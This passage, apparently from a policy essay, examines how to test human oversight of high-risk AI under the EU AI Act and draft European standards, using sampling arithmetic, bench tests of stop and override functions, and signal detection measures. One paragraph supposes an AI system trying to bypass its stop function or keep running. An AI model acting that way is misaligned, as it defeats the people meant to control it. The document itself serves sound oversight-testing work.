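One can also calculate how well a sampling plan performs. Suppose that 2% of the tool's rejections are clearly wrong, and a recruiter re-reads 50 rejections each week. The chance that the sample contains no wrong rejections is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. The recruiter would need to re-read 149 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. These figures assume that the recruiter recognises every error in the sample, so the real chance of catching one would be lower.

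This arithmetic doesn't need a laboratory, and an assessor could ask for it under a plain process requirement. A plan to "review a suitable sample" would satisfy a lenient clause, but if the clause required the calculation, the assessor could see when the sample was far too small.

#### Alert-triggered intervention

Here, either the system or a separate monitor has to detect the system's faults. Testers can check this by introducing known faults and counting the alerts. If they introduce 200 faults and the monitor raises alerts for 188, even an attentive overseer will miss the other 12.

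The number of false alerts matters just as much. Suppose the same monitor raises an alert in 5% of normal runs, and 10 runs in 10,000 are faulty. Over those runs, the overseer gets about 9 real alerts and 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of alerts are real. People would probably stop treating every alert as urgent. A clause that set a minimum share of faults caught but no limit on false alerts would encourage providers to set the monitor to go off all the time.

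#### Continuous monitoring

The display is the part of continuous monitoring that can be tested without human participants. A tester can check whether it shows what the system is doing, how far it lags behind, and what happens if the connection drops. A frozen screen that looks like normal operation is a serious defect, and it is easy to reproduce in a bench test. Continuous monitoring also depends on whether the person watching notices a problem, and testing that requires experiments with people.

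### Automation bias and interpretation

The first part of Clause 5.5, on awareness of automation bias, follows the wording of Article 14(4)(b). The second part, on testing for that bias, appears to go further than the law's text and is the most promising heading in the draft.

The clause probably doesn't set out a complete test protocol. Its two parts and the next clause, on interpretation, all begin on page 21, so the two parts together take up less than a page. That leaves little room to specify the number of participants, the kinds of error to plant and a pass mark. The clause could refer to another document for these, or it could require the provider to run some test and record the result.

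*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes a continuum of possible compliance tests for Article 14, from a checklist to an empirical test of whether oversight works in a specific context. The checklist has items such as whether the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs". Clause 5.5.1 looks like a checklist test, while clause 5.5.2 could be anywhere on the continuum.

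AESIA recommends building a "forced error" mode into the system to test the judgement of the people who will use it and how far they may be over-trusting it. The CV-screening tool, for example, could occasionally put a strong applicant near the bottom and record whether the recruiter notices. But this is a design requirement, and including the mode would not by itself show how many of these errors recruiters catch.

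Clause 5.6, the real counterpart of the invented clause 7.2 on displaying scores, calls for training material and support in interpreting outputs. Only a comprehension test would show whether that support works.

### Testing the intervention functions on a bench

Clause 5.7, "Functional requirements", covers four functions: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. These are close to points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4). Article 14 also mentions deciding not to use the system at all. The draft has no separate heading for this, though the general clause 5.7.1 may cover it.

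In ordinary usage, disregarding an output means letting it have no effect, overriding it means replacing it with another decision, and reversing it means undoing it after it has taken effect. A safe state is one the system can stay in without causing harm. The draft's definitions are in section 3.4 and may be narrower.

A bench test has the same four steps for each function. The tester triggers it, measures the delay, checks the end state and then looks for ways around it. For the CV-screening tool:

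| Function | What the tester does | Correct end state | A way around to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Marks one applicant's score as not to be used | Neither the ranking nor any connected program uses the score | The interview planner still reads a stored copy |
| Override | Moves the last-ranked applicant to the interview list | The applicant is still on the list after the next run | The nightly re-ranking moves the applicant back down |
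| Reverse | Withdraws a rejection that a recruiter has confirmed | The application is open again everywhere, and no letter goes out | The mail server has already queued the letter |
| Safe state transition | Stops a run halfway through 500 applications | No letters go out, and unscored applications count as unread | A second copy of the program carries on |

The third column needs the most care because a stop function can halt the software and still leave harm behind. For instance, if the tool treats the 250 applications it never scored as having a score of zero, half of the applicants lose their chance even though the button worked and the screen shows "stopped". A moving machine is often safe at a standstill, but software has no such obvious safe state, so the provider needs to define one before anybody can test it.

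The delay runs from the command to the end state. A tester who stops the clock when the button changes colour has measured only how quickly the screen responds. It also makes sense to repeat the test many times under heavy load and report the slowest result. If the tool usually stops within a second but takes 14 seconds while importing a large batch, the time budget should allow for 14 seconds.

Looking for ways around the function is less mechanical. The tester might try a second user account, a scheduled task, a lost network connection or a direct link from another program. The AI system itself might also bypass the function. VDE notes that providers must build in constraints that the system cannot override, and a test of those constraints has to include attempts by the system to continue. No list of such attempts is ever complete, so a pass means only that the tester found no way around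 the function in the time available.

An engineer can automate most of these bench checks and repeat them after every software update at almost no cost, and another laboratory can reproduce them. The main limitation is that a hospital may connect the tool to a personnel database that the provider has never seen, so an override that works on the bench might fail there.

#### Two confirmations for a biometric match

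Clause 5.8, on remote biometric identification, has the most specific headings in the draft. One is "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", and another calls for mechanisms that keep the reviewers independent.

A tester can try clear cases to check the Article 14 rule that two people must separately confirm a match. The system should refuse to release a match with no confirmation, with one, with two from the same account, or with one reviewer in favour and one against, and should release it only after two different people have confirmed it. To test whether they confirmed it separately, the tester can check whether the second reviewer's screen shows the first reviewer's verdict.

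A system can pass even if its two reviewers agree with everything. Still, this clause differs strikingly from the rest of the draft, most likely because the legislators had already decided what the result should be. For the other clauses, the drafters or the provider must decide that.

### Who sets the pass mark

For many of these tests, someone has to decide what result counts as a pass. The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is a likely place for that decision. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

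In the gas example, one provider might accept that 1 response in 20 takes longer than 5 seconds, while another might accept 1 in 5. Both criteria are objective, and an assessor can check whether each provider set its criterion before the test and whether the results meet it.

Whether 1 in 20 is tolerable depends on how often the fault occurs and how bad the result is. Suppose the fault occurs once in ten years at each site. With 1 late response in 20, a pipe bursts about once in 200 years at each site, which may seem acceptable to the owner of a single site. If the provider sells the system to 1,000 sites, there will be about five bursts a year. The provider chooses which of these figures to put next to its criterion, and a good assessor would ask for both.

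The risk management draft has a clause on testing, with headings for a test plan, testing in real-world conditions and test reports. Its definition of real-world testing mentions usability studies. A provider that wants to measure how overseers behave can therefore include those measurements in its file, even if prEN 18229-3 turns out to contain little on method.

But the same draft defines verification broadly, as confirmation by objective evidence that specified requirements have been fulfilled, and reviewing documents can supply that evidence. VDE describes human oversight as a risk control that the provider must implement and verify. Under the draft's definition, a provider could sometimes verify it without measuring anything. For example, if the requirement is to warn overseers about automation bias, a copy of the warning is objective evidence.

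Validation is more demanding than verification. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the enquiry draft of EN 18286, defines it as verification "where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended purpose". An engineer can verify the gas system by showing that the valve closes in the specified 2 seconds. Validating it also requires showing that 2 seconds is quick enough given the whole time budget, including the time the person takes.

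That quality management draft also listed real-world testing of whether risk controls are effective among the things that verification of fundamental rights risks "can include". It attributed its definition to prEN 18228, but the definition in the May 2026 version of prEN 18228 has no such list. The drafters may have moved the list to the clause on real-world testing or to the annex on fundamental rights, so its absence from the definition is only weak evidence that they lowered their ambitions.

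The risk management draft also has a clerical problem: it still refers to Part 1 of the trustworthiness standard by its old title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight". Because the reference is undated, the latest edition applies, and that edition covers only logging. A provider who followed the reference to learn about human oversight would therefore reach the wrong document. The European Commission requires such references to be clear and specific, so the drafters will presumably correct it. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), Germany took comments on the draft until 11 November 2026, so readers there could report the error.

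### Guidance, emergency stops and automated driving

An international standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in development. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* gives its scope as "guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems". It applies to every type of organisation and to the whole life cycle, and it extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, an earlier specification on how to keep automated AI systems controllable. The comment period on the draft ended in February 2026.

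The CEN-CENELEC quality management draft defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated and obligatory", and a nonconformity as the non-fulfilment of a requirement. Guidance may be very useful to a provider, but it is not obligatory, so an assessor cannot treat ignoring it as a nonconformity.

Other fields have gone beyond guidance and set testable requirements. EN ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires the stop function to be available at all times and to take priority over all other functions. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. A tester can check each requirement on the actual machine and fail a machine that does not meet it.

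Under EN ISO 13850, the manufacturer works out the stopping time from the risks of its own machine, much as the provider of the gas system has to. The standard sets no single time for all machines because one that suits a bread slicer would not suit a paper mill. It also treats the emergency stop as a backup, which may not replace guards and other protective measures. It is sensible to treat a human overseer as a backup too, at least where harm happens quickly.

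UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping in cars, does set times. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a transition demand, and it must escalate the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to minimise the risk, normally by slowing down and stopping. Except in a severe failure, it must give the driver at least 10 seconds from the demand to respond before it begins this manoeuvre.

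A tester can check all of this in a controlled test with an inattentive driver or no driver. The regulation gives the driver 10 seconds to respond and specifies what the car must do if the driver doesn't, so nobody has to prove that a particular driver would have reacted in time.

The same number would be useless for the gas main, where allowing the person 10 seconds would bring the total to 13 seconds. UN Regulation 157 can set a single figure because it covers one task in one kind of machine. BSI describes the scope of prEN 18229-3 as "not specific to any particular sector", so any single figure would be too generous for some systems and impossible to meet for others. The standard could still use the same structure by requiring each provider to state how long the overseer has to respond and to show in a bench test what the system does if the overseer fails to respond.

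## Testing whether overseers catch the system's errors

A bench test can show that the stop button on the CV-screening tool works, but the button only helps if a recruiter notices that something is wrong. The tool's more common failure is probably a wrong score that looks like any other score. To find out whether recruiters notice such errors, someone has to show them wrong scores and count how many they catch.

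### Checklists and experiments

Much of *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* is about the drawbacks of checklists and experiments, the two ends of its continuum.

Checklists are inexpensive, and auditors already know how to use them. Their main weakness is that a provider can tick every item while its overseers miss most of the system's errors. It is also hard to tell when a checklist is complete, because one can always add another item, such as the skills an overseer needs or the longest shift an overseer may work. Nobody has settled how often auditors should repeat the check. Langer, Lazar and Baum also warn that, without concrete standards, a provider can justify almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible.

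In an experiment, overseers watch the system for a set time while researchers record whether they spot wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. This gives direct evidence, but designing and interpreting the study requires people with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction. The result may not apply to another workplace, and the provider may have to repeat the study after a software update or a change of staff. The cost would be hardest on small companies, which also suffer most from the lack of testable standards because they have no compliance department to work out what the law requires.

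Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the answers aren't clear enough. This is sensible, but an assessor can learn little about oversight from a clear answer, such as confirmation that the overseer has received training. It might be better to decide whether to run an experiment based on how much the provider relies on the overseer to keep the risk down.

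### Awareness of automation bias and resistance to it

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a list of guiding questions for recruitment tools. Its questions on automation bias cover which design choices reduce it, what information the overseer gets, whether more than one person oversees each case, and whether overseers know how the bias could harm applicants. These are good questions, and a provider can answer them from its files. Another question, about how monitoring ensures "timely and accurate detection" of anomalies, comes closer to requiring a measurement.

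Article 14(4)(b) mentions only awareness of automation bias, which a questionnaire can measure. Measuring whether overseers resist the bias requires giving them wrong outputs and observing what they do.

Overseers may miss the system's errors even after training. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention. People skip their own checks more often when they have a lot to do, so a recruiter with 200 applications to finish by noon may skip checks even after recent training. Language models may add to the problem because their fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible.

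*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the Commission's JRC. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game that measured how much of a loan they would pay back. They trained AI models on the results, then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people.

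| Group | Professionals | What the AI used |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | – |
| "Fair" AI | 474 | Age, education, income and an interview score |
| "Generic" AI | 477 | The same, plus gender and nationality |

The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the professionals who used it that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals were as likely to follow it as the others were to follow the fair AI. Professionals favoured women when they had no AI but favoured men when they used the generic one. Its advice also counted against Italian applicants.

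*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the fuller report on the experiment, also gives participants' ratings of the AI they had used. Those who used the generic AI rated it about as fair and accurate as others rated the fair one. A questionnaire after the session would therefore not have revealed the problem, even though the researchers had pointed it out beforehand.

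The professionals often overruled the AI, so this was not simple automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Most participants would have earned more money by always following the AI's advice. An assessor who only counted overrides would have concluded that the professionals were monitoring the AI closely.

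The experiment was artificial. The "job" was adding up numbers, and pay depended on how well the chosen applicant did, with no reward for being fair. The generic hiring model was also more accurate, at 91.3% against 84.5%, so participants had some reason to follow it. The effect sizes probably don't carry over to a hospital, but the experiment is good evidence that telling overseers about a bias may not be enough.

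Discrimination needs a different kind of test from ordinary errors. An AI's recommendation of one man over one woman may be reasonable on its own, and the bias appears only over many choices. The JRC team therefore compared randomly assigned groups instead of counting the wrong outputs that people caught. Langer, Lazar and Baum point to a further difficulty, which is that fairness has several definitions that cannot all be met at once.

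An experiment at the University of Washington got around part of this problem. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview in each of four trials. They had no AI suggestions in the first trial, and neutral, moderately biased or severely biased ones in the others. Names and affiliations signalled the candidates' race. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so a consistent preference for one race would be bias by almost any definition. The participants' choices mirrored the AI's. A provider of a recruitment tool could copy this design fairly cheaply.

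### The steps of a detection test

Many errors do have a known right answer. If the CV-screening tool fails to read a scanned nursing certificate and ranks an experienced nurse last, the score is wrong. A test for such errors could go as follows:

1. Recruit working recruiters and give them the training that the instructions for use prescribe, and no more.
2. Prepare a set of scored applications with known right answers, in which a few of the scores are wrong. The errors should come from the tool's own past failures, because invented ones tend to be too obvious.
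3. Have the recruiters work at their normal pace, with normal interruptions, and don't tell them how many errors there are.
4. Record whether they accept or reject each score. Rejecting a wrong score is a hit, and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm.
5. Compare both rates with a pass mark written down before the test.
6. Find out why people missed what they missed.

The last step is easy to skip once the tool has passed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether a cue is accessible to the overseer from whether the overseer can notice it. If the screen never showed that the certificate had failed to load, no recruiter could have caught the error, and the provider has to change the screen. If the screen did show it, the remedy may be better training or fewer applications per hour.

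### Sensitivity and criterion

A hit rate means little by itself, because someone who rejects every score catches every error. Signal detection theory deals with this by combining the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F into two measures. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to overseers who have to detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. The measures are:

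d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a person tells wrong outputs from correct ones, and a person who guesses has a d′ of 0. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person needs before rejecting an output. It is positive for people who are reluctant to reject outputs and negative for those who reject them readily.

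Suppose that recruiters reject 80% of the wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones:

d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12

c = −½[0.84 + (−1.28)] = 0.22

The provider then adds a stern warning about automation bias to the screen and repeats the test. The recruiters now reject 90% of the wrong scores but also 20% of the correct ones. Their sensitivity is still 2.12, but their criterion has moved to −0.22. They catch more errors only because they reject more scores, both correct and wrong. If the pass mark were a hit rate of 85%, the tool would have failed before the warning and passed after it, although the recruiters are no better at telling correct scores from wrong ones. The pass mark therefore has to limit false alarms as well.

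If an overseer catches every error, their hit rate is 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), a study of how people spot hazards in images, used a common correction that replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials. With this correction, an overseer who catches 20 out of 20 errors has a hit rate of 0.975.

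Studies of AI assistance often report only accuracy, or how often people agree with the AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that these figures can hide a change in people's decision threshold. It compares AI that gives a recommendation with AI that helps people examine a hypothesis. With the second kind, people keep about the same threshold as they have without AI.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied the same two measures, sensitivity (d′) and criterion, to language models that acted as overseers. The models accepted or rejected recommendations, some with planted errors, that came with a longer or shorter record of the steps behind them. One hypothesis was that elaborate records would lower d′ by making errors harder to see. The study found that these records shifted the models' criterion. A provider that measured only accuracy could not have distinguished this shift from a change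 in sensitivity. Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, who may react differently, so the result is mainly useful as an example of the method.

### The effect on the final error rate

Applicants are affected by the decisions that remain after the recruiter has looked at the scores. Suppose that 5% of the tool's scores are wrong, and that recruiters reject half of these and 2% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 scores:

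- 50 are wrong, of which the recruiters catch 25 and miss 25
- 950 are correct, of which the recruiters wrongly override 19
- 44 decisions are wrong in the end, or 4.4%

The recruiters' oversight has reduced the error rate from 5% to 4.4%, a small reduction for a measure that takes up a recruiter's day. If the recruiters wrongly overrode more than about 2.6% of the correct scores, they would introduce more errors than they corrected.

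The next table shows the same calculation for other recruiters. The calculation assumes that rejecting a wrong score always leads to the right decision and rejecting a correct score always leads to a wrong one.

| Recruiters | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0% | 0% | – | 5.0% |
| Rarely reject | 37% | 0.7% | 2.12 | 3.8% |
| The example above | 50% | 2% | 2.05 | 4.4% |
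| Before the warning | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 10.5% |
| After the warning | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | 19.5% |

The recruiters who catch 80% of the errors more than double the number of wrong decisions, because they also override some correct scores. Correct scores outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest false alarm rate produces many mistakes.

If a rejected score instead leads only to a second reading of the application, a false alarm adds ten minutes of work, while a nurse can still lose an interview because of a missed error. The recruiters who reject 10% of the correct scores may then be the best choice. Setting a sensible pass mark therefore requires knowing what happens after an override and how bad each kind of mistake is.

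### How many errors to plant

Suppose the pass mark is a detection rate of at least 90%, shown with 95% confidence. If recruiters caught only 90% of errors, they would catch 28 in a row with a probability of 5.2%, and 29 in a row with a probability of 4.7%. The test therefore needs 29 planted errors, and recruiters must catch all of them. The same calculation gave 59 participants for the gas main, where the pass mark was higher. Allowing one miss raises the number of planted errors to 46, and allowing two raises it to 61.

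These figures hold only if each error is caught or missed independently of the others, which is not the case when one person judges them all. If 7 in 10 recruiters read carefully and catch every error, while the other 3 approve whatever the tool suggests, the average detection rate is 70%, well below the pass mark. A provider that tests one recruiter on 29 errors still has a 70% chance of passing. If it tests 29 recruiters on one error each, the chance is about 1 in 31,000.

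When recruiters differ this sharply, the provider needs 29 of them, however many errors each one judges. Three recruiters judging ten errors each would be enough if they hardly differed. Real recruiters are somewhere in between, and the provider won't know where until it has tested a few.

The errors also need to vary. A test with 29 unreadable scans shows that recruiters notice unreadable scans, but not whether they notice that the tool undervalues foreign qualifications.

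Such a test need not take long if the tool makes errors often. With an error rate of 5%, the provider could give each of 29 recruiters 20 applications, one of them with a wrong score. At two minutes per application, that is 40 minutes each and about 19 hours in total. However, a 40-minute session is too short to show whether recruiters miss more errors when they are tired or bored.

If the tool is wrong only once in 200 applications, each recruiter has to read 200 to see one error, which takes most of a working day. Testers can save time by planting more errors than the tool really makes.

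### Why people miss rare errors more often

Planting more errors is likely to inflate the share that overseers catch, because people miss a larger share of the things they look for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses two experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. One group worked through 12 blocks of 80 images in which 10% of the cells were cancerous. Although they knew the percentage and had practised with feedback, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. In both experiments, as the proportion of cancerous cells rose, students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms.

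Signal detection theory suggests that this is partly reasonable behaviour. A recruiter with a sensitivity of 2.12 who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should set the criterion at

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the proportion of wrong scores. At 5%, this gives 2.94/2.12, or 1.39. The recruiter then catches 37% of the errors and raises almost no false alarms, like those in the table who rarely reject. If half the scores are wrong, the best criterion is 0, and the same recruiter catches 86%. A provider could thus report 86% from a test with many errors when the rate at work is 37%. Real people don't calculate like this, so the gap will differ in practice, but the blood cell experiments point in the same direction.

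Telling participants to behave normally may not remove the effect, because people also learn from what they see during the test. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these showed cancerous cells. The rest came with feedback, and the share showing cancerous cells was 20% for some users and 50% for others.

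Users who saw 20% cancerous cells in both sets missed about 35 to 40% of them. Those who saw 50% in the feedback set missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although their set without feedback was also 20% cancerous. A training round full of errors just before a provider's test could therefore improve the score.

A deployer could use the same effect to its advantage. The "forced error" mode that AESIA recommends would show recruiters more errors at work, and they would probably become more alert if the tool told them afterwards what they had missed. They would also raise more false alarms, which matters a good deal when 95% of the scores are correct.

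Adding a second person helps less than expected, because people who miss rare items for the same reason tend to miss the same ones. Epping and colleagues took the majority vote of seven students on each image. The majority did better than the average student at most proportions, but in the 10% group it missed even more. If each person is more likely to be wrong than right, adding votes makes the result worse.

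The Article 14 rule on biometric matches is better designed than a majority vote because either reviewer can block a match. But if each reviewer wrongly confirms half of the false matches, a quarter of them get through when the reviewers' mistakes are independent, and up to half when they are not. A test of the rule should give both reviewers the same cases and count the false matches that both confirm.

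Accurate systems are harder to test than inaccurate ones because their errors are rarer, so recruiters get less practice at catching them and the provider has to run a longer test. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged the output of an AI they knew was usually but not always right, and concludes that giving such people useful help is far from trivial.

### Usability validation of medical devices

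Medical device makers have tested products with users for years under IEC 62366-1, an international standard on usability engineering. Emergo by UL (2023), a consultancy, says regulators outside the US, including in the UK, widely accept the standard.

The manufacturer first describes who will use the device and where. It then works out which mistakes could hurt someone, such as a nurse setting an infusion pump to ten times the right dose. It improves the design through small "formative" tests, and finally runs a validation test, in which typical users use the finished product to carry out the tasks where a mistake could cause harm. Emergo by UL notes that regulators strongly encourage formative tests but don't formally require them, and that a device rarely passes validation without them.

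The rules on participants would suit AI systems well. In its advice on validation tests for the US market, Emergo by UL tells companies not to use their own employees or prominent experts, because neither group is typical of users, and says participants must live in the US except in special circumstances. A provider that sells a recruitment tool across the EU would have to decide whether a test with German recruiters is enough to show how Portuguese ones would perform. The JRC experiment gives some reason for doubt, since German and Italian professionals each preferred applicants of their own nationality.

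The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a new final version of its guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), in August. An earlier FDA text advised testing at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If all 15 succeed at a task, the test shows with 95% confidence only that at least 82% of such users would succeed, so it could not support a claim of 90%.

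Medical device validation relies more on analysis than on statistics. When a participant makes a dangerous mistake, the manufacturer has to find out why and consider whether a design change would prevent it. Neither IEC 62366-1 nor the FDA sets a pass rate for all devices. This is a process requirement, in the terms used for the draft AI standards, and it includes a compulsory test with people. It has worked for products as different as inhalers and infusion pumps, which partly answers the objection that no standard could require such tests for every kind of high-risk AI system.

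Device validation is an imperfect model for testing oversight because it mostly checks whether people can operate a device that works properly, whereas an overseer has to notice when the system is wrong. The sponsor of an oversight test would therefore have to plant errors in it. A session of an hour or two with an observer in the room also cannot show how a recruiter behaves after six uneventful months.

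Article 8 of the AI Act, in the amended text that the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) published, lets providers of products that contain AI and fall under Section A of Annex I include the testing that the Act requires in procedures they already have under product law. The maker of a device that highlights tumours on scans might therefore be able to add some wrong highlights to its usual validation test to see whether overseers catch them.

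### Article 9 and the pass mark

Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, may already require a pass mark for human oversight. Paragraph 6 (European Commission, *Article 9*) requires testing to ensure that high-risk systems comply with the requirements of "this Section", which includes Article 14, on human oversight. Paragraph 8 requires testing before the system goes on the market, "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Together, the two paragraphs require providers to choose a measure of human oversight, set a threshold and test against it.

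But the article is about testing systems, and it does not state that the metrics must measure people. A provider could require the override function to take effect within two seconds in 99.9% of trials. That is a probabilistic threshold set in advance, it concerns Article 14, and it can be tested without a recruiter. The eighth paragraph also arguably cannot apply in the same way to every requirement in the section, because some, such as the duty to keep technical documentation, are not probabilistic.

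The fifth paragraph makes it harder to leave people out of the testing. The provider must judge the residual risk, which remains after all protective measures, to be acceptable. It must also consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer. If the provider counts the recruiter as a protective measure, the residual risk depends on how many errors recruiters catch and how many correct scores they reject. In the examples above, the final error rate ranged from 3.8% to 19.5% with the same tool, so a provider that has measured neither rate can only guess at the residual risk.

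The provider could avoid guessing how well recruiters catch errors by showing that the risk would be acceptable even if they approved everything. It would still have to meet Article 14, but its risk assessment would no longer depend on the recruiters. Article 9 is probably best read as requiring providers that do rely on recruiters to set a threshold for the recruiters' performance. No court has decided this, because the duties don't apply yet.

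Even on this reading, the law leaves the number to the provider. The provider can avoid an arbitrary choice by working back from the share of final decisions that may be wrong. If that limit is 2%, the tool is wrong 5% of the time, and recruiters wrongly override 0.5% of correct scores, then recruiters have to catch about 70% of the errors. Someone still has to set the 2% limit, which means judging how much harm to applicants is tolerable, and a software company is not obviously the right body to do that.

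A relative pass mark would need less of that judgement. The recruiter with the tool would have to do better than either the tool or the recruiter alone. To test this, the provider needs a group working without AI, as in the JRC experiment. The standard would be modest, since recruiters who bring the error rate from 5% to 4.4% already beat the tool, but it would at least catch cases where oversight makes results worse.

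Public bodies could also set the number, either in a standard for recruitment tools or in common specifications from the Commission. Article 15(2) also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". The last phrase could cover how well people and systems perform together, but the paragraph only requires encouragement and is mainly about the system's technical performance.

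Walter (2023) argued in a policy brief that people should oversee AI only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the given case. Walter also wrote that the AI Act did not consider human error in supervision at all, which is an overstatement because Article 14 mentions automation bias. An article in The Parliament Magazine called for the Act to require tests of human oversight. It reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations after several rounds with the algorithm. It also gave examples of oversight that works, such as drivers who take over from an autonomous car in time and child welfare experts who correct wrong advice. Because these results are mixed, it would be hard to defend a single detection rate for all high-risk systems, or an assumption that a particular system's overseers are good at catching its errors.

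Deployers may not learn the result even when a provider runs a good test. Article 15(3) requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy, but no equivalent rule covers the accuracy of the system and its overseer together. The hospital could therefore learn from the instructions that the tool is wrong 5% of the time, but not that final decisions were wrong 4.4% of the time when recruiters checked the tool's output.

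## Checking instructions for use

A hospital that buys the CV-screening tool learns about its accuracy, weaknesses and controls mainly from the instructions for use. Article 13 requires these instructions to be concise, complete, correct and clear. An assessor can check whether they are complete and correct by reviewing the documents, but needs to test them with readers to check whether they are concise and clear.

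| Quality | How to check it | A failure in the CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Compare the instructions with the list in Article 13(3) | Nothing about how the tool keeps its logs |
| Correct | Compare each statement with the test records | An accuracy figure that no test supports |
| Concise | Watch how long readers take to find an answer | The warning about scanned documents is on page 140, and most recruiters give up before they reach it |
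| Clear | Ask readers to explain a passage and say what they would do | Recruiters take a score of 71 for a probability |

### Completeness and correctness

To check completeness, an assessor can go through the list and note the page where each item appears. However, this method can pass an item that has almost no content. "Results may contain errors" would count as a statement of limitations, but a recruiter wouldn't learn from it that the tool reads scanned certificates badly.

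Checking correctness takes longer, because the assessor has to find the evidence for each statement:

| Statement in the instructions | Record to compare it with | What the assessor might find |
|---|---|---|
| The tool scores 95% of applications correctly | Accuracy test report | The provider tested an earlier version |
| The tool stops within one second | Bench tests of the stop function | It took 14 seconds during a large import |
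| The tool treats foreign qualifications fairly | Risk file and error reports | Testers reported low scores for Polish nurses |

Checking each statement in the instructions against the test records finds false statements but not missing ones. To find omissions, the assessor has to list the failures in the test records and look for each one in the instructions.

A figure can also match the records and still mislead the hospital. Suppose the provider tested the tool on 900 typed applications and 100 scanned ones, and it scored 873 of the typed ones and 77 of the scanned ones correctly. The total is 950 out of 1,000, so the declared accuracy of 95% is correct. But a hospital that receives 40% of its applications as scans should expect an accuracy of about 89%, with more than twice as many wrong scores as the instructions suggest. The assessor should therefore ask for the accuracy on each kind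 of application as well as the total.

### The draft transparency standard and the ISO/IEC taxonomy

The draft standard on transparency, prEN 18229-2, is the obvious place for more detailed rules on instructions. DIN lists a draft edition dated January 2027, so a German comment period will probably open soon. The listing still uses the old title about accuracy and robustness.

The published scope is worded like that of the human oversight part and includes both requirements and guidance, so the draft should contain criteria that a provider could fail to meet. DIN doesn't list this part's contents, so it is unclear whether any requirement calls for a test with users. The scope doesn't mention one, but scopes rarely describe methods.

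The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), also has a clause on instructions, and VDE's outline of the oversight requirements included them too. A provider may therefore have to combine rules from three documents into one manual. Each passage could satisfy its clause while the manual as a whole is too long or confusing for a recruiter. An assessor who checks clause by clause could easily miss this.

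A related international standard is already finished. ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 12792, a taxonomy of the information that people may need about an AI system, and CEN adopted it unchanged as a European standard. It has four levels:

- the context, such as effects on workers, consumers and the environment
- the system, including its intended purposes, limitations and the uses it is unsuitable for
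- the model inside the system
- the datasets

The taxonomy would help an assessor write a more detailed checklist than the one in Article 13(3). For example, it has separate entries for "functional limitations" and "precluded uses", so the assessor would notice if the instructions contained only a vague sentence about possible errors.

But the taxonomy is mainly a list of things to consider. Some entries don't apply to every system, and an organisation may weigh the benefits and drawbacks of disclosing each one. The standard defines transparency as making appropriate information available to the relevant people, which a provider can do without checking whether they understand it. None of its headings covers testing the information with readers. The heading on verification and validation only concerns giving people information about those activities.

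### How companies test medicine leaflets

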